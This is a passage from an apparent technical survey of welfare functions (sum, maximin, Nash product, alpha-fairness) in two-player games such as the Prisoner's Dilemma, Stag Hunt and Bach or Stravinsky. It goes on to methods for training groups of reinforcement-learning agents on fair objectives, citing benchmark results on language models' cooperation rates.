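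This advantage depends on applying the function to expected payoffs. Hall and colleagues distinguish equality of expected outcomes from equality of realised outcomes. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), on when generative AI tools should query their users, applies alpha-fairness to realised outcomes. If the function is applied that way, tossing the coin helps the couple much less, because one of them gets only 1 whichever evening is chosen. The calculations that follow use expected payoffs.

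### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the usual notation for this game's payoffs, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. With R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, the outcomes score as follows.

| Outcome | V_1, V_2 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
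| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Only one defects | 5, 0 or 0, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All three functions select mutual cooperation. Letting the agents randomize with a shared coin doesn't change this, because every mixture has a total of at most 6, so the smaller payoff is at most 3 and the product at most 9. The same argument works in any game where the outcome with the highest total also gives both agents the same payoff. Any other outcome can be turned into that one by evening out the payoffs and then, if the total is still lower, raising both. A function therefore cannot rank anything above it if the function satisfies weak Pareto and the weak transfer principle and small errors in the payoffs don't upset its rankings.

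Mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium. A coin doesn't help with this, because defection pays more whatever the other agent does.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 1,535 short stories about AI risks, each built on a small symmetric game. In one story, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The same model chose for both sides, without communication. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, both sides cooperated in 47 percent of cases. When the models saw only the payoffs, they chose mutual defection about 91 percent of the time. The welfare optimum was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how the models approached the choice.

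### When exploitation has the higher total

Raising T from 5 to 7 keeps the usual ordering of payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R > P > S), and defection is still each agent's best action. But the two agents' payoffs now total 7 when one exploits the other, and only 6 when both cooperate.

| Policy | V_1, V_2 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
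| Agent 1 exploits agent 2 | 7, 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Each privately cooperates with probability 5/6 | 3.08, 3.08 | 6.17 | 3.08 | 9.51 |
| A shared fair coin picks who exploits whom | 3.5, 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 12.25 |

The sum selects exploitation and is indifferent about who exploits whom. Among the four pure outcomes, maximin and Nash welfare still select mutual cooperation. They do slightly better if the agents mix privately. If each cooperates with probability q, each expects

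3q² + 7q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 5q − 3q²,

which is largest at q = 5/6. Occasional defection pays here because a lone defector gains 4 while the other agent loses 3. The two sometimes defect at the same moment, however, and this uses up most of the benefit.

The functions no longer disagree once the agents can correlate their actions. If a shared coin toss decides which agent exploits the other, each agent's expected payoff is 3.5, and all three functions rank this policy first, although the sum ranks permanent exploitation of one agent equally high. But this policy is not an equilibrium either, because the agent that loses the toss gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

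*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* remarks that people do not usually count maximising the sum as a bargaining solution. The reason is that it can violate individual rationality, the requirement that nobody end up with less than they would get without an agreement. In the permanent version, the exploited agent gets 0 when it could secure 1 by defecting.

Many definitions exclude such games. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls a matrix game a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if the agents have at least one motive to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). With R = 3, S = 0 and T = 7, the condition 2R > T + S fails, since 6 is less than 7. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conditions and describes 2R > T + S as a preference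 of the group, which assumes that a group prefers the higher total. In effect, the definition admits only games in which the utilitarian sum agrees with the other functions about cooperation.

Without the condition 2R > T + S, the functions can select different outcomes as the temptation payoff T rises. With R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and comparing only pure outcomes, the sum selects exploitation once T exceeds 5, and the Nash product does so once T exceeds 9. Maximin always selects mutual cooperation because the exploited agent gets only 1. For their own method, Xu and colleagues assume that T × S is at most R², which is also the condition under which Nash welfare selects mutual cooperation. They say that this holds for standard payoff matrices. It follows from 2R > T + S when payoffs are positive, because two numbers with a given total have the largest product when they are equal.

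### The Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Garrido-Merchán uses these payoffs.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

Hunting the stag together has the highest sum (8), minimum (4) and product (16). Both hunters get the same payoff and the total is the highest, so a shared coin cannot improve on this outcome. This time it is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. Hunting hare together is another equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to stag gets 1 instead of 3.

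The difficulty is that each player must trust the other to hunt stag. If the partner hunts stag with probability s, stag yields 4s + (1 − s) on average and hare always yields 3, so stag is better only if s is above 2/3. Against a partner who chooses at random, stag yields 2.5 on average, which is less than hare. Leibo and colleagues describe this as defection out of fear, without greed. In their version of the game, a lone stag hunter gets 0 and two hare hunters get 1 each, so stag is better if s is above 1/2. All three functions select the same outcome in both versions, although hunting stag requires more trust in the first.

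In the Stag Hunt stories of Cobben and colleagues, the models reached the best outcome 57 percent of the time on average, ranging from 20 to 85 percent. A different welfare function could not have improved these results, because every reasonable one selects that same outcome.

### Bach or Stravinsky with equal stakes

Bach or Stravinsky is a later name for the battle of the sexes. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test environments for multi-agent learning, traces the older name to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa. In the renamed game, two friends each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. In Stastny and colleagues' version, the payoffs are (3, 2) if both choose Bach, (2, 3) if both choose Stravinsky, and (0, 0) if they choose differently.

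Without a shared coin, the two concerts tie under all three functions, since each has a sum of 5, a minimum of 2 and a product of 6. If a shared coin picks Bach with probability p, the expected payoffs are (2 + p, 3 − p). The sum is 5 for every p, so the utilitarian function gives every p the same score. The minimum is largest at p = 1/2, where each friend expects 2.5. The product, 6 + p − p², is also largest at p = 1/2, where it is 6.25. Maximin and Nash welfare therefore select the fair coin. Following the coin is an equilibrium, as it is with opera and football.

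Private randomisation is again no substitute for shared randomisation. In the mixed equilibrium, each friend expects a payoff of 1.2, less than the 2 they would get from attending their less preferred concert together. No other private mixture raises the minimum above 2 or the product above 6.

*Melting Pot 2.0* describes the game as a tension between reward for the group and fairness between individuals. In this version, a fair coin removes the tension because it equalizes expected payoffs without lowering the total. *Melting Pot 2.0* also calls the game asymmetric because the row and column players have different payoff matrices. Stastny and colleagues use the definition that matters for welfare, calling a game symmetric if (b, a) is attainable whenever the payoff pair (a, b) is. By that definition, the game with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3) is symmetric.

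Stastny and colleagues write that in symmetric games all impartial welfare functions recommend the fair coin, which is too strong. Some impartial functions rank it below either concert. For example, the sum of squared payoffs satisfies anonymity and, for positive payoffs, strong Pareto, yet it gives each concert 13 and the fair coin 12.5. The claim also needs the transfer principle, which rules out functions that favour inequality. Even then, functions like the sum score the fair coin and the concerts equally.

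Some evidence suggests that shared signals help language models. In Cobben and colleagues' Bach or Stravinsky stories, models matched their choices only 47 percent of the time. The researchers then added to six models' prompts a description of a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. Across all games, this raised the share of outcomes with the highest sum by 31 percentage points, more than any of the other four arrangements they tried. Because this figure combines several kinds of game, it does not show how much the signal helps in Bach or Stravinsky.

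### Bach or Stravinsky with unequal stakes

Stastny and colleagues also use an asymmetric version, in which agent 1 cares much more about Bach than agent 2 cares about Stravinsky.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both concerts are equilibria and both are Pareto-optimal. If a shared coin picks Bach with probability p, the expected payoffs are

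V_1 = 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p,

V_2 = p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p.

Each increase in p gives agent 1 two units for every unit that agent 2 loses. The three functions weigh this exchange differently.

The sum is 4 + p, which is largest at p = 1. The agents always go to Bach and get (4, 1). The minimum is always agent 2's payoff, 2 − p, and this is largest at p = 0. They always go to Stravinsky and get (2, 2). The Nash product is

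(2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p².

Its slope is 2 − 4p, which is zero at p = 1/2. The agents toss a fair coin and expect (3, 1.5).

| Policy | V_1, V_2 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also selects the fair coin. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the most that agent 1 could hope for is 4, and the most that agent 2 could hope for is 2. The solution therefore requires V_1 to be twice V_2:

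2 + 2p = 2(2 − p),

which gives p = 1/2. Each agent then gets 75 percent of its best possible payoff.

All of these policies are equilibria, because an agent that leaves the agreed concert always sits alone. They are also Pareto-optimal for every value of p. The choice of function therefore affects only how the agents share the benefit of meeting, and agent 1's payoff under the sum is twice its payoff under maximin.

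The agreement between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky is an accident of the numbers. Halving agent 1's payoffs would make this particular game symmetric, and neither solution depends on the scale of one agent's payoffs, a property that the sum and maximin lack. To see the two separate, let agent 2's payoff at the Bach concert be b instead of 1, somewhere between 0 and 2. The optimal probabilities of Bach are then:

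- **Sum:** p = 1 for every b.
- **Maximin:** p = 0 for every b.
- **Nash welfare:** p = b/(4 − 2b), up to a maximum of 1, which it reaches at b = 4/3.
- **Kalai-Smorodinsky:** p = 1/(3 − b).

At the extremes of this range, the sum and maximin each impose a large loss on one agent for a small gain in their objective. At b = 0.1, the sum still selects Bach every time, which raises the total only from 4 to 4.1 while agent 2's payoff falls from 2 to 0.1. At b = 1.9, maximin still selects Stravinsky every time, which halves agent 1's payoff from 4 to 2 and gains agent 2 only 0.1. Nash welfare selects Bach about 3 percent of the time at b = 0.1 and always at b = 1.9, while Kalai-Smorodinsky selects it 34 and 91 percent of the time, respectively.

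### Between the sum and maximin

Alpha-fairness connects these answers. In the game with b = 1, differentiating the alpha-fair welfare of (2 + 2p, 2 − p) with respect to p and setting the result to zero gives

2(2 + 2p)^(−α) = (2 − p)^(−α),

which rearranges to

(2 + 2p)/(2 − p) = 2^(1/α).

The left-hand side is the ratio of agent 1's payoff to agent 2's. Raising p gives agent 1 two units for each unit that agent 2 loses, so it increases welfare until a unit for agent 2 counts twice as much as a unit for agent 1. Under alpha-fairness, this happens when the ratio reaches r = 2^(1/α), which gives p = 2(r − 1)/(r + 2).

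| α | V_1/V_2 | Probability of Bach | V_1 | V_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2.52 | 0.67 | 3.35 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.24 | 2.49 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.09 | 2.19 | 1.91 |
| towards infinity | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The ratio cannot exceed 4, its value when the agents always go to Bach. At α = 1/2 the formula gives exactly 4, so every α from 0 to 1/2 selects the same policy as the sum. Setting α to 0.3 to protect agent 2 therefore has no effect in this game.

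An inequality penalty subtracts k times the gap between the payoffs from their sum. The gap is 3p, so the result is 4 + (1 − 3k)p, which is linear in p. Maximizing it selects Bach every time if k is below 1/3 and Stravinsky every time if k is above 1/3. No value of k makes the fair coin the unique choice, and raising k from just below 1/3 to just above it lowers agent 1's payoff from 4 to 2.

Unequal weights on the agents can produce any division. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) describes a generalisation by Kalai that drops the symmetry between the agents and raises each agent's gain to a power, with the powers adding to 1. If agent 1's power is w, the weighted product is largest at p = 3w − 1, limited to values between 0 and 1. Powers of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 for agent 1 give the same p as maximin, Nash welfare and the sum, respectively. Someone who sees only the resulting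 policy cannot tell whether the designer cared about the worst-off agent or gave agent 2 more weight.

### Ties without a coin

Without the shared coin, Nash welfare no longer selects a unique policy, because Bach (4 × 1) and Stravinsky (2 × 2) both have a product of 4. Mixing independently lowers the product. If each agent tosses its own fair coin, they meet half of the time and their expected payoffs are (1.5, 0.75), with a product of about 1.13.

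The tie does not contradict Nash's theorem that his solution is unique. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* states the theorem for a convex set of payoffs, meaning one that contains every point on the line between any two of its members. Flipping a shared coin adds those points, and the best of them is halfway between the payoffs of the two concerts.

Ties are a problem for learning agents because small errors then decide the outcome. Suppose training overestimates agent 2's payoff at the Bach concert as 1.01. Without a coin, the products become 4.04 and 4, so the agents always go to Bach. With a coin, the same error only moves p from 0.5 to about 0.51.

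Without a coin, alpha-fairness also switches abruptly between outcomes as α changes. With x = 2^(1 − α), the alpha-fair score of Bach minus that of Stravinsky is (x² + 1 − 2x)/(1 − α) = (x − 1)²/(1 − α). The numerator is positive unless α = 1, so the agents always choose Bach if α is below 1 and Stravinsky if it is above 1. The gradual compromise in the table is possible only for agents that can correlate their choices.

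The coin also makes the Nash solution easier to compute. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the Nash solution of a matrix game by adjusting the probabilities of the joint strategies step by step. The logarithm of the Nash product is concave in these probabilities, so the procedure cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum. However, the number of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of agents. N agents with M strategies each have M^N joint strategies, so ten agents with two strategies each need 1,024 probabilities.

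If the agents meet repeatedly, taking turns can replace the coin. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes trained bots that play one concert for two rounds and then the other for two rounds. Over many rounds of the asymmetric game, alternating concerts gives average payoffs of (3, 1.5), the same as the fair coin. Discounting slightly favours the agent whose preferred concert comes first. If the agents alternate every round, starting with Bach, a discount factor of 0.96 per round gives weighted averages of about 3.02 and 1.49.

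Maximin requires no coin flip in this game, because the concert it selects already gives both agents the same payoff, but some other games require one. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) describes a grid game in which two players race to their goals from unequal starting positions. One joint policy gives them 32.13 and 42.13, and another gives them 85 and −10. Playing the second about a tenth of the time gives each player 37.2, the maximin value. The sum selects only the second policy, which totals 75 against 74.26 for the first, although one player then loses 10. Equalizing the payoffs lowers the total by less than 1 percent in the grid game, compared with 20 percent in Bach or Stravinsky.

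### Social dilemmas and bargaining problems

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a social dilemma, in which agents that pursue their own payoffs may miss an outcome that would be better for both. The asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is a bargaining problem, which Stastny and colleagues define as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. The agents would gain from agreeing on any of these equilibria but disagree about which one to choose. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not a bargaining problem, because its only equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal. The Stag Hunt is not one either, because both hunters prefer the same equilibrium.

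*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) studies a bargaining problem in route planning. Two agents travel to different destinations and can save time by passing certain points together, which may require one of them to wait. The paper proves that a pure equilibrium always exists. There are often several, and they divide the time saved differently, so the paper compares methods from bargaining theory for choosing among them.

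The categories overlap. Chicken meets both definitions, since the drivers have a motive to defect and each prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. Repetition can also turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a bargaining problem, because patient agents who can punish defection can sustain mutual cooperation as well as agreements under which one of them sometimes defects.

A social dilemma need not be symmetric either. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the conditions separately for each agent, with payoffs R_i, T_i and so on for agent i. The following game meets these conditions.

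| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 9, 0 | 2, 1 |

Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The sum and the Nash product select mutual cooperation, with or without a shared coin. Maximin also selects it among the four pure outcomes, but the minimum is higher if agent 1 always cooperates and agent 2 defects half of the time, so that each expects 4. This needs no shared coin because only agent 2 randomises. Compared with constant mutual cooperation, agent 1 loses 4 units and agent 2 gains 1. Agents told to cooperate in an asymmetric dilemma may therefore still disagree about how to share the gains.

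Welfare functions can narrow the choice in a bargaining problem. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two equilibria with payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second is Pareto-optimal because agent 2 prefers it, but no impartial function that satisfies Pareto ranks it first. Anonymity requires (15, 10) to rank level with (10, 15), which is better for both agents than (1, 11). Stastny and colleagues conclude that an agent that insists on (1, 11) is being unreasonable. A shared coin weakens this conclusion. If the agents use it to play the second equilibrium one third of the time, both expect 10.33, which is more than the 10 that the worse-off agent gets in the first equilibrium. Maximin therefore gives some weight to an equilibrium that it would never select by itself, while the sum and Nash welfare give it none.

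Another way to describe the difference is by who would gain from leaving a poor outcome. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) calls a situation a collective dilemma if some alternative has a higher total, and a Pareto dilemma if that alternative also gives each agent more. In its model, two agents either explore or stay where they are. When the alternative must itself be a stable equilibrium, Pareto dilemmas are rare, and most dilemmas are conflicts of interest in which no such alternative benefits both agents. Two agents who always go to the Stravinsky concert in the asymmetric game also face a conflict of interest, because moving to Bach would raise the total from 4 to 5 but halve agent 2's payoff. All welfare functions that satisfy weak Pareto favour leaving a Pareto dilemma, but whether they favour leaving a conflict of interest depends on the function.

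How often the choice of welfare function matters therefore depends on which games the agents play. In the scenarios of Cobben and colleagues, utilitarian, maximin and Nash welfare identify the same best outcomes 90 percent of the time, and every exception is a game of chicken. Because of this agreement, they report only utilitarian results in their main text. But they restricted the benchmark to symmetric games, where such agreement is to be expected, and the models could not toss a shared coin. They expect their findings to carry over to asymmetric versions of the same dilemmas. The models' failures to cooperate may carry over, but the agreement between welfare functions probably will not, since a choice between payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2) is enough to make the functions disagree.

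## Training a group of agents on one welfare function

A designer who controls the training of every agent can replace their separate rewards with one shared objective, W(V_1, …, V_n). All agents then try to raise the same number, so their interests no longer conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that maximises the sum of payoffs has no reason to defect against a cooperator, because defecting lowers the total from 6 to 5. The agents still have to find the joint policy that maximises W, which is much easier for some choices of W than for others.

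### Adding up the rewards

The utilitarian welfare function is easy to train on. At each step, the designer gives every agent the reward r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n. Discounting and taking expectations are both linear, so the value of this summed reward is V_1 + V_2 + … + V_n. The result is a common-payoff game, which any learning method for a single reward can handle.

No such step-by-step reward exists for Nash welfare or maximin, because the best choice at one step depends on what the agents get at the others. Suppose the first step of a task gives two agents (6, 0), and the second step offers a choice between (2, 2) and (1, 3). On the second step alone, (2, 2) has the larger product, 4 compared with 3. Over the whole task, however, (2, 2) gives totals of (8, 2) and a product of 16, while (1, 3) gives totals of (7, 3) and a product of 21. Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve a decision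 process, works backwards from the end and finds the best continuation from each state regardless of what came before. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) points out that dynamic programming therefore does not apply to most fair objectives.

The fair problem turns back into a utilitarian one in a case studied by Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, where a central platform coordinates many identical participants, such as a taxi company and its drivers. If the platform shuffles the drivers' labels at random before it starts any given policy, each driver expects the average of the original values. A concave welfare function that ignores labels never ranks this equal outcome below the original one, and when all values are equal, every function in the family they study returns that common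 value. The platform can therefore maximise the drivers' average, provided it considers only policies that treat all drivers alike. In practice, it decides how many taxis should do each thing and then assigns the drivers at random. The drivers are equal only in expectation, however, and the argument fails if they differ in ways that matter.

### Weighting each agent's gradient

Most modern methods improve policies by gradient ascent. They estimate how the objective would respond to a small change in each parameter and then move the parameters in the direction that raises it. Write θ for the parameters of all the agents' policies. By the chain rule,

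∇W = (∂W/∂V_1) ∇V_1 + (∂W/∂V_2) ∇V_2 + … + (∂W/∂V_n) ∇V_n,

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ. Each ∇V_i is the direction that would help agent i most, and its weight is the amount by which W rises per unit of V_i. For the sum, every weight is 1. For alpha-fairness, the weight is V_i^(−α), so the agents who have least pull hardest on the policy.

The asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game shows what this does in one step. If a shared coin picks Bach with probability p, the agents' expected payoffs are (2 + 2p, 2 − p). Suppose they currently always go to Bach, so p = 1 and the payoffs are (4, 1). Raising p adds 2 units to agent 1's payoff for each unit it takes from agent 2, so the slope of W with respect to p is 2 × 4^(−α) − 1. The table shows one step in which p changes by 0.1 times this slope.

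| α | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Slope of W | New p | New V_1, V_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4, 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.95 | 3.9, 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 1 | −0.875 | 0.91 | 3.83, 1.09 |

With α = 0, the agents would go to Bach even more often if they could. With α = 1, they start to move towards the other concert, and the weights change as they do. At payoffs of (3, 1.5), the weights are 1/3 and 2/3 and the two effects cancel. Training stops there, with the agents choosing between the concerts by a fair coin flip, which maximises Nash welfare.

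Maximin is the limit as α grows. At (4, 1), agent 2 has 4^α times the weight of agent 1, which is about a thousand times at α = 5 and a million at α = 10. In the limit only the worst-off agent counts, so the gradient of W is that agent's own gradient. This makes maximin awkward to train when payoffs are close. At (2, 2) the minimum has a kink, and an algorithm that follows whichever agent is behind may switch back and forth between them. The generalised Gini function, which weights agents by rank, also has a kink wherever two agents swap ranks. If it gives the worse-off agent twice the weight of the better-off one, the gain and the loss in this game cancel for every p above 0, and the gradient is zero.

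In larger games nobody can differentiate the values by hand, so the algorithm estimates the gradients from experience. It uses an advantage, A_i(s, a), which is how much higher agent i's expected return is after the joint action a in state s than its average in that state under the current policies. Ordinary methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely. To train on W, the designer keeps a separate value estimate for each agent and replaces the single advantage with a weighted sum of all the agents' advantages, using the weights from the chain rule.

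### Agents without a central critic

*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) used this gradient for agents that each see only part of the system. In one task, nine agents control the traffic lights at nine intersections, and fairness means keeping waiting times low at all of them. Each agent estimates its own advantage from local observations, ignoring the effects of the other agents, and sends the estimate to them. The agents then combine these estimates with the welfare weights.

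An agent that receives such a combined signal cannot easily determine whether a good result came from its own action or from another agent's. Zimmer and colleagues therefore gave each agent two policies. A self-oriented policy learns only from the agent's own reward. A team-oriented policy learns from the welfare function, and it takes as input the self-oriented policy's suggested action probabilities and the running scores of neighbouring agents. If an agent has fallen behind, its team-oriented policy can copy the suggested probabilities. Early in training the agents mostly act on the self-oriented policy, but the probability of doing so falls steadily and reaches zero halfway through training.

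The main test was a game called Matthew Effect, in which ten agents of different sizes collect resources, and each resource makes the agent that collects it larger and faster. The two-part design produced higher total income and more equality than a version that trained one network directly on the welfare function. This was true for both alpha-fairness (with α = 0.9) and the generalised Gini function. Replacing the self-oriented policy with a random one lowered performance, so the improvement did not come merely from the extra inputs. In the traffic task, the Gini version had the lowest waiting times of all the methods tested. Alpha-fairness could not be used there because its formula needs positive values and the rewards were negative waiting times.

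A variant with a central critic, which receives all observations and actions during training, reached the lowest inequality in a smaller scheduling task but performed poorly in Matthew Effect, which has ten agents. Decentralised training may therefore be preferable for large groups, even though it uses less information.

Zimmer and colleagues also proved that, with linear function approximation and other standard assumptions, training converges to within some distance of the best welfare. The distance depends on estimation errors, including the error from ignoring one agent's effect on another. The whole task need not be a convex optimisation problem, although they call it one because W is concave. W is concave in the agents' values, but those values need not be concave in the policies. For example, suppose two agents each choose between two actions, and each gets 1 if their choices match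 and 0 otherwise. If they independently pick the first action with probabilities x and y, each agent's expected reward is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). This is 1 when both always pick the first action or both always pick the second, but 1/2 when x = y = 1/2, whereas a concave function can't be lower midway between two points than it is at both of them.

### How fast a fair policy can be learned

Mandal and Gan asked how much welfare a learner must lose while it learns how its environment works. In their setting, a single learner picks actions that affect n agents with different rewards. This setting includes a group of agents under central control if each joint action counts as one action of the learner, although ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions.

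They first argue for Nash welfare from four conditions. Three are strong Pareto, anonymity and a form of continuity. The fourth, which matters most, requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio between each agent's values under them. Going from (2, 2) to (4, 1) doubles agent 1's value and halves agent 2's, and so does going from (2, 8) to (4, 4), so both pairs must be ranked the same way. Nash welfare satisfies this because it ranks each pair as a tie. Maximin violates it by preferring (2, 2) in the first pair and (4, 4) in the second. The condition amounts to assuming that the size of each agent's units carries no information, and someone who thinks that payoffs are already on a common scale has no reason to accept it.

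Mandal and Gan also prove that, with n agents, the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives every agent at least 1/n of what it would get under the maximin policy. This guarantee is weak for large groups, but they show that no better one holds in general.

Their measure of learning speed is regret, the total shortfall in welfare over T episodes compared with always using the best policy. The algorithm keeps a set of models of the environment that are consistent with its experience, plans as if the most favourable one were true, and updates the set after each episode. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and leaving out logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than

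- H²S√(AT) for maximin and the generalised Gini function, and
- nH^(n+1)S√(AT) for Nash welfare.

Because regret grows with the square root of T, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about four times as many episodes. The bound for Nash welfare is exponential in the number of agents, and a lower bound that is also exponential shows that no algorithm can avoid this. Much of this growth reflects the scale of Nash welfare, which is a product of n values that can each be as large as H, so it can be as large as H^n. As a share of H^n, the bound is nHS√(AT), which grows only linearly with n. This is less reassuring if some agents can only ever get small values, because the best possible product is then far below H^n.

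*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) extends Nash-welfare regret to agents who receive rewards with several components and value those components differently. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses policies that were optimised for the sum of expected returns and generally do not maximise a generalised Gini function of them.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network that takes the welfare weights as an input, so that a user can choose among fair policies after training. Their theoretical result is that a policy that maximises a generalised Gini function also maximises some ordinary weighted sum of the values, which allows them to build on existing methods for weighted sums. This can fail if policies must be deterministic. Suppose three deterministic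 policies yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). A Gini function with weight 0.9 on the lower value and 0.1 on the higher picks (4, 4), which is not the best policy for any weighted sum. If the learner can toss a coin between the first two policies, it gets (5, 5) on average, which has a higher Gini score than (4, 4) and also maximises the plain sum. Siddique and colleagues find that random policies improve fairness, and so do policies that keep track of the rewards each party has received so far and can favour whoever is behind.

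### Updating one agent at a time

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Trust-region methods therefore limit how far a policy can move in one update. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. With several learners, this limit is not enough, because each agent's estimate treats the other agents' policies as fixed.

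*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two agents and a shared reward. The reward is 0 if both choose action 0, 2 if exactly one chooses action 1, and −1 if both do. Suppose each agent currently chooses action 0 with probability 0.7, so the expected reward is 0.75. Given the other agent's current policy, action 1 yields 1.1 on average and action 0 yields 0.6. If both agents update at the same time, each switches to action 1 and they get −1, the worst possible reward. If agent 1 switches first and agent 2 then responds to the new policy, agent 2 chooses action 0 and they get 2.

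Zhong and colleagues based a family of algorithms on this. In each round the agents update in a random order, and each accounts for the changes earlier agents have just made. The versions for trust-region methods are HATRPO, which enforces the limit on the KL divergence directly, and HAPPO, which uses an approximation that needs less computation. Both maximise a single shared reward, so with several rewards they maximise the sum.

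Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted them to alpha-fairness. They object that guarantees for earlier fair methods, including that of Zimmer and colleagues, often assume a concave objective. Their own objective is alpha-fair welfare with a small constant ν added to each value to keep it above zero, averaged over the possible starting states s_0. The change to the algorithm is the one that the chain rule suggests. It uses a fair advantage,

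A_F(s, a) = Σ A_i(s, a) / (ν + V_i(s_0))^α,

in place of the ordinary one. The values in the denominator are those at the start of the episode, so the algorithm has to carry the starting state along. One round then goes as follows.

1. The agents act for several episodes with their current policies.
2. The algorithm estimates each agent's values and advantages separately, and combines them into the fair advantage.
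3. It puts the agents in a random order and changes the first agent's policy to raise the expected fair advantage, within the limit on the size of the change.
4. It reweights the recorded data to reflect this change, moves on to the next agent, and continues to the end of the order.

The theoretical version replaces the fixed limit with a penalty on the size of each change, large enough to cover any error in the estimate. Each agent can always keep its old policy, which has an estimated gain of zero, so the best update never has a negative gain. Welfare therefore never falls from one round to the next, and because rewards are bounded, it converges. Xu and colleagues prove that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the shared objective, meaning that no agent could raise W by changing only its own policy.

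One lemma in the proof is too strong. It bounds the gain in welfare using only the states that the old policy visits, which fails if the new policy leads to states that the old one rarely reached. The theorem still holds, because at the end point no agent has a better action in any state, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, even if that leads to different states. A more important restriction is that the theorem assumes exact advantages. The practical algorithms, alpha-fair HATRPO and alpha-fair HAPPO, estimate advantages with neural networks and replace the penalty with simpler limits, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

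An equilibrium of the shared objective can also be far from the best joint policy. Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma train on maximin welfare and currently defect. The worst-off agent gets 1, and would get 3 if both cooperated. But an agent that switches to cooperation alone lowers its own payoff, and therefore the minimum, so neither has a reason to switch. Mutual defection is not an equilibrium if the agents maximise the sum of payoffs, because a lone switch to cooperation raises the sum from 2 to 5. It is also not an equilibrium under Nash welfare if the agents can randomise, because an agent that cooperates with probability 3/8 while the other defects raises the product of expected payoffs from 1 to about 1.56. The choice of welfare function therefore affects both which joint policy is best and where agents can get stuck during training.

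### Apples in Harvest and CleanUp

Xu and colleagues tested their algorithms in Harvest and CleanUp, two grid worlds that researchers often use to study social dilemmas. In both, an agent gets a reward for each apple it eats and can "zap" another agent, which sends that agent to a random location.

In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, and faster where there are more of them. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but if the group eats too much, the supply never recovers, so every agent has to show restraint. In CleanUp, apples grow only while pollution in a nearby river stays below a threshold, so some agents have to clean the river at least some of the time. Cleaning earns no reward and leaves less time for eating.

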